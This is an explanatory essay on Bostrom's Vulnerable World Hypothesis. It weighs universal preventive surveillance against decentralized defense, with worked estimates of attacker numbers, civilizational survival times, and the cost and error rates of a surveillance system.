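# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis: Global Preventive Policing or Decentralized Defense

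## The vulnerable world hypothesis and what is in dispute

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that technological progress will at some point put civilization in extreme danger unless policing and cooperation between states become far stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*. People disagree about how likely such a danger is, and about whether the right response is to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack or to build a world in which attacks do little harm.

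Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way of putting one back. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or a technology. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). On the whole they have been very good for humans, whose population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. European ships and weapons were close to a black ball for many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, but they came from outside, and no civilization seems to have drawn its own. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees little sign of care in how humanity chooses what to invent.

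### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

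Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea. He can't persuade many of them not to publish without explaining why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. Physics departments close. Their former students and professors wonder what was so dangerous, and some of them work it out. A few tell colleagues to show that they know, and somebody who opposes the ban publishes on principle. Even if no American talks, scientists in other countries will make the same discovery.

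The remaining option is to control the ingredients. Banning metal is not feasible, because civilization depends on it. A government could stop the production of glass and seize batteries, but glass shards would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and people would hide batteries before the police arrived. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen to destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under informants and police raids, and anyone caught with banned materials would be executed on the spot. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb, and the danger returns as soon as a recovering society relearns how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

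The story shows that secrecy and material bans would fail for a technology with these particular properties, but not for every dangerous technology. Real nuclear weapons need a scarce ingredient, and controls on it have worked fairly well. Nine states have the bomb, and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. It is therefore useful to ask whether a dangerous technology depends on an ingredient that can be controlled as plutonium is. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), points out that obtaining this ingredient is most of the difficulty in making a nuclear weapon. Electricity containing the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000. A Brookings estimate puts the American B83 bomb at about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including development but not operating costs.

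### The hypothesis stated exactly

In its precise form the VWH is a conditional. If technological development continues, then humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is Bostrom's name for today's world order, which he describes by three features:

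1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems among themselves, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
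3. Diverse motives. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, and some, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom uses it more broadly, to include states' incomplete control over the people within them. Murders still happen in well-run states that forbid them, but a society can live with that failure rate as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

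Bostrom also defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population of just over eight billion is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know when things would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance or world government. He presumes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept far more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional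 destruction of whole regions. He also thinks people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.

A vulnerability can be temporary. In the easy nukes scenario, the danger starts with the discovery and ends if somebody develops an affordable way to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if technology regresses so far that nobody can make the bombs. If no protective technology is possible, the world stays vulnerable for good, and Bostrom suspects this may be the case for nuclear weapons.

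### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes is the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the case might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the case would count, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably last no more than a few years.

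In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few strong actors, usually states, hold destructive power and have incentives to use it. The example is a "safe first strike" with nuclear weapons. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because submarines were so hard to find, and this removed much of the incentive to strike first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have suffered fairly little harm, and a government that did not want war might have attacked for fear that the other side was about to.

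A Type-2b vulnerability involves a great many people rather than a powerful actor. Each has an ordinary reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

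Type-0 covers accidents. In "surprising strangelets", a high-energy physics experiment sets off a reaction that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the Earth. Physicists have analyzed this possibility and found its probability negligible, but Bostrom is more worried that such an analysis could contain a hidden flaw. He cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as a precedent. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. A disaster counts as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck alone, so that even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. If rivalry led people to take a risk they knew about, Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a.

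The types differ most in the motives they require. Both kinds of Type-2 vulnerability come from ordinary people and governments responding to incentives. Type-1 requires someone with very unusual aims and a tool so widespread that such a person is bound to have it. Bostrom therefore prescribes preventive policing mainly for Type-1 and global governance for Type-2. Some cases would need both, because if one malicious release could kill billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

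The worry about states long predates this vocabulary. On 28 November 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must inevitably destroy itself. According to the record of the UK Parliament (1945), he expected atomic bombs to become far more destructive and far cheaper. He had no faith in "paper prohibitions", because a state that is planning a war loses more by obeying one than by breaking it. He wanted a single international body, strong enough to fight a great power, to have a monopoly on atomic energy. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum, call the speech arguably an early expression of the VWH. It closely fits Type-2a and doesn't mention lone attackers. The body Russell wanted does not exist, and there has been no nuclear war so far. Whether that counts against his argument depends on how much luck was involved,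 which historians still dispute. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also cites scholars such as Kenneth Waltz, who thought the probability of war was very low throughout.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom leaves open whether the VWH is true, but says that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization could still avoid doom by leaving the default condition in time. He calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he takes its strength to be roughly proportional to the probability that the VWH is true. His paper also gives some opposing reasons, including that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion and that a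 world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter 2021 account for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe again decline to judge whether the reasons in favor outweigh those against.

Bostrom does argue that a general ability to survive black balls, as opposed to protection against particular ones, would require both much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives does little against Type-1 vulnerabilities, because a few people whose motives don't change may be enough to cause devastation. Secrecy and bans on materials fail in cases like easy nukes. To resist the conclusion, a critic has to show that Bostrom ruled out an alternative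 too quickly, or that black balls that would defeat every other measure are improbable.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the urn metaphor led Bostrom to move too fast. Drawing balls is random, but technologies depend on one another in ways that researchers can trace. Ćirković proposes that researchers map this "tech tree" in advance, without needing to know every technology in it, so that they can find the black balls and leave them undrawn. Bostrom had already conceded some of this, suggesting that we imagine balls whose texture hints at their color and strings that tie some balls to others. In the easy nukes scenario, however, knowing where the danger lies is most of what an attacker needs, so a map detailed enough to show it would itself leak the dangerous information. Mapping looks more useful for dangers that still take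 years of engineering after somebody has spotted them, and Ćirković offers it as an addition to Bostrom's proposals.

### The friendly world and the problem of evidence

Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make it "near-inevitable that civilization will be extinguished", even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He describes it as a very rough converse of the VWH and thinks of the two as ends of a continuum. But Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 percent of humanity, while Nielsen's is the end of civilization. A technology that was sure to kill two billion people but very unlikely to kill the rest would make both hypotheses true, so the VWH can hold even if extinction is unlikely.

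As Nielsen notes, neither hypothesis is testable in the usual sense. Both concern all possible future technologies, and humanity will explore only a small part of these. A cheap invention that wiped everyone out would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but nobody would be left to record the result, and it would not show that the outcome had been near-inevitable.

One argument against the plausibility of the VWH is that if some trivial recipe for catastrophe existed, the catastrophe would have happened by chance long ago. Nielsen answers that random processes go through the possible arrangements of matter extremely slowly, while a person who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones. To show how a danger can stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly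 know fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark and set the sands burning across the planet. Nielsen has run only basic checks on the chemistry, so the example shows that such a world is conceivable, not how likely Earth is to resemble it.

### Two remedies

If the VWH has a serious chance of being true, one remedy is to stop attackers everywhere. In the fullest version, every person would wear a device that monitors them continuously. The other remedy is to make attacks fail or do little harm, whoever launches them. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's program for this is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025).

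The VWH as worded allows only one way to avoid likely devastation, which is to exit the default condition. Anyone who relies on defense alone is therefore betting that the hypothesis is false, or that people can make it false by building the right defenses early enough. Nielsen gives a reason to take this bet seriously, which is that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building codes. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive first, but he doubts that this is enough where destruction keeps its advantage over defense no matter how far technology advances.

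The two remedies conflict most over Type-1 vulnerabilities. Type-0 involves no attacker. In Type-2a the dangerous actors are governments, and a state's surveillance of its citizens does not restrain the state itself. In Type-2b the authorities can usually punish polluters afterward and tolerate a few who escape. A Type-1 attacker could be anyone and may need to succeed only once, so stopping every attacker means watching everyone, while a defense has to work against attackers no one has identified. How much either approach has to achieve depends first on how many potential attackers there are.

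## Why a very small number of destructive people could be enough

In the argument about Type-1 vulnerabilities, the death toll is the number of people able to use a destructive technology, multiplied by the share of them who want to, the share of attempts that succeed, and the deaths from each success. A toll of more than 15 percent of humanity, or about 1.23 billion of today's 8.2 billion people, meets the definition of civilizational devastation.

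Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. Suppose that the share is exactly one in a million and that everybody has the means, as with easy nukes. That makes 8,200 attackers. If one attack in ten succeeds and each success kills 2 million people, about 1.6 billion people die. If only one in twenty succeeds, the toll is about 820 million, which is below the threshold. The break-even success rate is 7.5 percent. Other changes move the total much further:

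| Case | Willing people | Successful attacks | Deaths per success | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8,200 | 820 | 2 million | 1.6 billion |
| One attack in twenty succeeds | 8,200 | 410 | 2 million | 820 million |
| One person in ten million is willing | 820 | 82 | 2 million | 164 million |
| The weapon is a tenth as deadly | 8,200 | 820 | 200,000 | 164 million |
| One person in a hundred is able | 82 | 8 | 2 million | 16 million |
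| One in a hundred is able, and the weapon is a pathogen | 82 | 8 | 2 billion | Above the threshold after one success |

Deaths per successful attempt matter most because they can increase the most. A success rate of 10 percent can rise tenfold at most, while one weapon may be thousands of times deadlier than another.

For weapons that destroy cities, the multiplication overstates the deaths. The world doesn't have 820 cities of more than 2 million people, many attackers would choose the same famous targets, and survivors would leave the cities. But a deep and lasting economic collapse also counts as devastation, and losing a few hundred cities might cause one long before 1.23 billion people had died.

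Bostrom says the existence of people willing to cause mass destruction almost follows from the law of large numbers, but he doesn't derive the figure of one in a million. Anyone picked at random has some small chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, and among billions of people some will. He sees the same motives in malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, though he adds that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. The attackers wouldn't have to know one another or coordinate. Hardly any group could destroy several hundred cities, but several hundred strangers could do it by each destroying one.

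In the small-bomb example that Bostrom calls "moderately easy nukes", the weapon takes a team of five to build, so 8,200 willing people could form at most 1,640 teams. If every team succeeded and each bomb killed 50,000 people, 82 million would die, about a fifteenth of the threshold. In the pathogen version, "moderately easy bio-doom", one success is enough to reach the threshold. If 100 teams try and each has a 3 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent.

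### Why halving the residual might not help much

One response is to reduce the number of people who want to do this, for example by countering extremist ideas. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would directly remove only 5 or 10 percent of the Type-1 risk, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that the number is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for devastation could therefore be more than a thousand or just one.

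Bostrom doesn't show the calculation, but a simple reconstruction gives his figures. Assume that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall within each order of magnitude in some range (a "log-uniform" prior). Halving the residual shrinks it by 0.30 orders of magnitude, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30. This prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new size and the old one. The chance of that is 10 percent if the range spans three orders of magnitude and 5 percent if it spans six.

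The reconstruction assumes that the residual is already big enough to cause devastation in most cases. The result is very different when few people can use the technology. If only 1,000 laboratory workers have the skill and one person in a million is willing, the chance that any of them is willing is about one in a thousand, and halving the residual halves that chance.

Bostrom accepts that a new technology may need specialized equipment and training for several years, and that closer screening of laboratory staff could reduce the risk during that time. The United States already requires laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to assess the people who get access to them. But someone turned away in one country can look for a laxer one. The rules also focus on samples of microorganisms, although information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

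### How long a civilization would last

The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimated how long a civilization survives once many individuals can destroy it. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other technical civilizations in a galaxy full of planets. His model has two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization. P is the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year, on purpose or by mistake. They act independently, the weapon never fails, and its first use ends civilization. The probability that civilization survives for y years is then

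C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The exponent is the number of person-years that must pass without anyone using the weapon. Setting C(y) to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifespan of 1,000 years, each leader can have at most a 0.035 percent chance per year of ending it. To estimate how large E could become with biotechnology, he searched the medical database PubMed for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The articles listed about 1.56 million author names, roughly 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. He uses the count to suggest how many people might be able to exploit some future technique, and doesn't claim that all of them could engineer an organism today.

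In Sotos's model, if new techniques gave 10,000 people the means to end civilization, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year, civilization's median survival time would be about 700 years, but the risk of its ending would reach 1 percent within ten years. Sotos also imagines a million hospital workers who routinely write genetic programs into viruses to treat cancer. If those viruses could spread easily, keeping the ten-year risk to 1 percent would require each worker's yearly chance of ending civilization to be below one in a billion, which he thinks human nature may not allow.

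If one person in a million is willing, and each willing person has a 10 percent chance of acting in any year, the average P in the same formula is one in ten million. The median survival time would then be about 39 years if all 180,000 frequent authors could end civilization, and about four and a half years if all 1.56 million authors could.

In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos generalizes, devastation in Bostrom's sense would come almost at once. The model begins with ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. They would initially release such agents at a rate of about 1,000 a year. The model can look more hopeful because, on average, 8,000 years pass before fewer than 4,000 people are left, but that is how long the remnants of the population last after the initial devastation.

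The formula's most doubtful feature is that it applies the same chance, P, to everyone again each year, when willingness to kill billions is probably more of a lasting trait. If one person in a million has this trait, there is an 84 percent chance that nobody in a group of 180,000 does, and the group is then safe from deliberate attack at first. Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would shorten survival, and gives the example of one person who learns the skill in order to end civilization. That person would end it quickly, but if the trait is rare and lasting, most groups of this size contain nobody like that, and their civilizations would outlast the median that the formula gives. Some of the risk returns as new people join the group or existing members change their minds.

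Someone could also destroy the world by accident. The philosopher Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines that 500 people in a population of ten billion have access to a "doomsday button" and that each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pushing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so in a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent. If each person's chance were one in 10,000, the total would be about 5 percent. Screening people for bad motives would not reduce this risk, since Torres sees no apparent link between moral character and avoiding errors.

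### Whether defenses could keep E at zero

Better defenses reduce E, because Sotos includes only people who could carry out a civilization-ending attack. He calls this approach straightforward but challenging, and he doubts that defenders could keep E at zero for long, since an attacker blocked by one defense can switch to another weapon. If a million different biological attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, civilization could be exposed for a million years. Influenza A has about 14,000 nucleotides, the letters of its genetic code, and changing two of them gives about 880 million variants, though only a small fraction would behave differently.

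A remedy also has to arrive in time. Unless people can be vaccinated before the attack, somebody has to detect it, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute the remedy before the disease takes hold. Governments may decide too late, and an attacker could target their decision-making. Sotos considers letting people keep the remedies and decide for themselves when to take them, but says no government trusts its population enough to do this. Some defenses may even be impossible in principle. All known organisms adjust the activity of their genes to their environment, and if a weapon exploited this ability, the only protection might be to remove the ability.

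These objections are strongest against drugs and vaccines designed for one agent, and weaker against measures that don't depend on knowing the agent, such as filtering the air. Sotos also points out that an attack doesn't have to be very lethal if it disrupts the infrastructure a crowded world depends on, and stockpiled medicine would not prevent that. He leaves open whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero.

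### Who has wanted to do it

The closest real case to the attackers in these models is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) write that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe the group had to bring about the coming apocalypse. After failing to win election to parliament, Aum turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

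Al-Qaeda also tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used them. Al-Qaeda's largest attack, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, a number he describes as insignificantly small by the standards of his paper. Both organizations had money and members, but neither came close to devastating civilization.

Most terrorists don't want to destroy humanity. As Torres points out, the Irish Republican Army could not reclaim Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and the Islamic State needed the Middle East to survive so it could rule there. The exceptions include apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists, and people who, like school shooters, want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Negative utilitarians, who hold that morality consists in minimizing suffering, could in theory conclude that they should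 end all life, although Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this philosophy. They report that the radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few. They also cite a 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal* that called for research on a virus that would kill only humans.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Someone who destroys a city in a failed extortion plot has none of these aims but still adds to the destruction in the easy nukes scenario. Counting only people who want to end the world would underestimate the number of attackers when a weapon destroys one city at a time. Such a count is more accurate for a pathogen that kills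 billions, although it leaves out anyone who misjudges how far the disease will spread.

Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that, among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they think acting alone is much harder than acting in a group, and that few ideologies could persuade a whole group to destroy the world. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or the collapse of global civilization in the near to medium term.

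This is good evidence against a high success rate with the weapons that such groups have been able to get, but much weaker evidence about Type-1 vulnerabilities, which by definition remove most of the technical difficulty. Biotechnology is already becoming easier to use. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention a small Canadian company that synthesized the horsepox virus, a harmless relative of smallpox, in 2017. They think terrorists might be able to use an existentially dangerous microbe in the "not-too-distant future", although experts disagree about how quickly the remaining obstacles will disappear. If one person could do the work of a group, the shortage of shared ideologies would no longer protect anyone.

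### Ćirković's two criticisms

Ćirković questions this account of both the supply of dangerous technologies and the supply of dangerous people. He objects that all three features of the semi-anarchic default condition matter only after a technology exists. His proposed map of the tech tree would help earlier, because nobody can use a black ball that is never drawn. He compares the map to a good mechanic's rough idea of what a car's tens of thousands of parts do and which are likely to fail.

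Some historical evidence supports each side. H. G. Wells described nuclear warfare in a 1914 novel, which helped inspire Szilard's idea of the chain reaction. But Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A map would also need updating as the world changes. Nielsen notes, for example, that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. Ćirković concedes that a comprehensive map is far off but places the burden of proof on anyone who calls it impossible.

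He also objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group of people. He proposes that totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and totalitarian ideologies, radicalizes a significant fraction of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young Chinese astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor, and the military later recruits her to a secret radio base, where she answers a message from an alien civilization by inviting it to invade Earth.

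The idea is plausible, but Ćirković supports it with a novel and general scholarship on totalitarianism and gives no data on real attackers. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, though the broad definition of totalitarianism might cover the group's ideology.

The Ye Wenjie effect matters for policy because surveillance could set off a vicious circle, in which stronger surveillance and policing gradually produce totalitarian conditions that radicalize more people. In an unpoliced world, doubling the residual would usually add only about 5 to 10 percent to the risk, by the same reasoning as for halving it. But if one success is enough for devastation and the police stop 99.999 percent of 8,200 would-be attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 8 percent. If the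 surveillance itself doubles the number of attackers, that chance rises to about 15 percent, so the Ye Wenjie effect would do the most damage where policing is closest to working.

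## Preventive policing by universal surveillance

Bostrom arrives at universal surveillance by elimination. He wants a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities that works whatever humanity invents next, so he rejects any measure that a single plausible kind of black ball would defeat.

### Ruling out the alternatives

Bostrom rejects a complete halt to invention partly because he counts scientific ideas, organizational techniques and even ideologies as technology. He favors selective restraint instead. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a smaller and cheaper enrichment process would remove an important barrier to making bombs and only make nuclear energy slightly cheaper. But somebody has to recognize that a line of research is dangerous before anyone can avoid it, and restraint usually only delays a discovery, though delay is still useful. Researchers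 often say that if they don't develop a technology, someone else will. Bostrom answers that if their work made no difference to the timing, they would be wasting their time.

Changing people's motives fails because a few exceptions are enough to defeat it, and secrecy fails for the same reason. If 50 scientists know a dangerous fact and each has a 5 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but the law doesn't restrict inventors who never apply for one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 automatically classifies all information about nuclear weapons design, whoever produces it, but the American magazine *The Progressive* published hydrogen bomb secrets in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of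 Energy. Scientists' argument over whether to publish certain avian flu research drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom admits that successful secrecy would leave no public record, so the known cases may make it look weaker than it is.

Controls on materials don't work when the ingredients are as common as glass, and deterrence doesn't work on people who would act even if they were certain to be caught. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure, and publishing an assessment can show attackers what is possible.

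The remaining option is to stop attackers after they begin preparing and before they finish. The case against the other measures is convincing when each is considered alone, but they don't all have the same weaknesses. Secrecy might delay a weapon for ten years while controls on one ingredient keep it away from 99 percent of the people who could otherwise build it. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures like these, including background checks for laboratory staff and better tracking of equipment, but he maintains that they protect against only some black balls, perhaps temporarily. The importance of this limit depends on how likely the remaining black balls are, which he doesn't estimate.

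Bostrom also says little about making attacks less harmful. Nuclear weapons may keep their advantage over defenses while computer viruses lose theirs, so ruling out the alternatives to surveillance requires examining defenses against particular weapons.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how intensive preventive policing could become. The name comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell.

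In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activity in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police arrest or otherwise penalize the small fraction of people who refuse to stop after repeated warnings. People may remove the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Encrypting messages doesn't hide a plot, because the cameras see whatever people type or read.

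The system automatically blurs intimate body parts and can conceal faces until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officers. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized clip, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This variant would cost much less but would miss anyone who had never attracted suspicion.

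Bostrom presents the details of the panopticon only as an illustration and chose the Orwellian names on purpose. A reader of the draft still argued, in the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, that he should reconsider the passage before publication. Critics have sometimes taken the panopticon for a complete policy. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacks it, but in a discussion of the essay, the essayist accepted a commenter's objection that Bostrom never calls it a cure for everything.

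The system's ability to stop an attack depends on how long the weapon takes to deploy, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from behavior that nobody wants to ban. If five people have to work for a year on one bulky bomb, officers have a year of footage from five tags. In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, so officers have only a few hours to intervene. If the work took one minute, the graded response would be a weakness, because the attacker could finish while the officer was still asking for a better view.

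Making a pathogen might take a year, but the work would be hard to tell apart from legitimate laboratory work. The cameras would show someone moving clear liquids between tubes, as many laboratory workers do every day. The difference would lie in the genetic sequence, so the software would need to analyze the biology as well as the movements. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already handle a considerable part of the Type-1 vulnerabilities, but he doesn't say which part.

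### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He doesn't say which measure of GDP he used, and the share depends on it. At that price, monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. That is 0.98 percent of 2025 world GDP at market exchange rates (about $117 trillion), but less than 0.6 percent at purchasing power parity (over $200 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. When he published the paper in 2019, the claim held only at purchasing power parity, because monitoring 7.7 billion people would have cost about 1.2 percent of GDP at market rates.

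Bostrom assumes the $140 figure and gives no breakdown. It comes to about 1.6 cents an hour for the device, video transmission and storage, machine analysis and officers' wages. The figure is a world average. In a country with an income of $1,000 per person, it would take 14 percent of income, so richer countries would probably have to pay much of the bill. Bostrom expects the system to save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Those savings would be smallest in countries that now spend little on these services.

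### False alarms and missed attackers

Almost everyone under surveillance would be innocent, so even a small rate of false alarms would affect a great many people. Specificity is the share of innocent people whom the system does not flag. The table assumes a population of 8.2 billion and a system that catches nearly all plotters.

| Specificity | Innocent people flagged | Per plotter, with 8,200 plotters | Per plotter, with 820 plotters |
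|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 82 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.9 percent | 8.2 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99.999 percent | 82,000 | 10 | 100 |

Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,200 plotters, this ratio requires a specificity of 99.99 percent and puts 820,000 innocent people in prison. It roughly matches another policy he mentions, imprisoning anyone who has more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city, because at exactly 1 percent there are 99 innocent people for each plotter. Since only one person in a million is a plotter, reaching even 1 percent takes evidence that is about 10,000 times more likely to appear for a plotter than for an innocent person.

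False alarms do much less harm in the Panopticon, where they lead first to a conversation. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the 8.2 million daily cases would take about 171,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which the world could easily afford. But if the software made a new decision every minute with the same error rate, it would flag the average person about once a day, and the work would take more than 160 million officers. To keep the workload near the first estimate, the error rate per decision would have to be closer to one in a million.

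Missed attackers are a harder problem when one success is enough to devastate civilization. Let m be the chance that the system fails to stop any given plotter, and suppose that the failures are independent. The chance that it stops all 8,200 is

(1 − m)^8,200

For this chance to be 90 percent with one group of plotters, m can be at most about 0.0000128, or one failure in 78,000. At that failure rate, if ten groups of the same size appeared over time, the chance of stopping everyone in all ten would be about 35 percent.

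Human review adds another way to fail, because an officer can dismiss a real alarm but cannot catch a plotter the software missed. The software, the officer and the police unit all have to succeed. If they share the permitted failures equally, each can fail only once in about 230,000 cases. Officers would also get almost no practice at recognizing plotters. With 8.2 million false alarms a day and each plotter flagged once in a year, an officer would see one real plotter in about thirty years of work.

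Assuming that failures are independent makes the requirement stricter than it might be in practice. If the system had a one in a thousand chance of a flaw that let every plotter through, and otherwise worked perfectly, its average failure rate would be one in a thousand, but it would have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping everyone. However, plotters would be searching for such a flaw.

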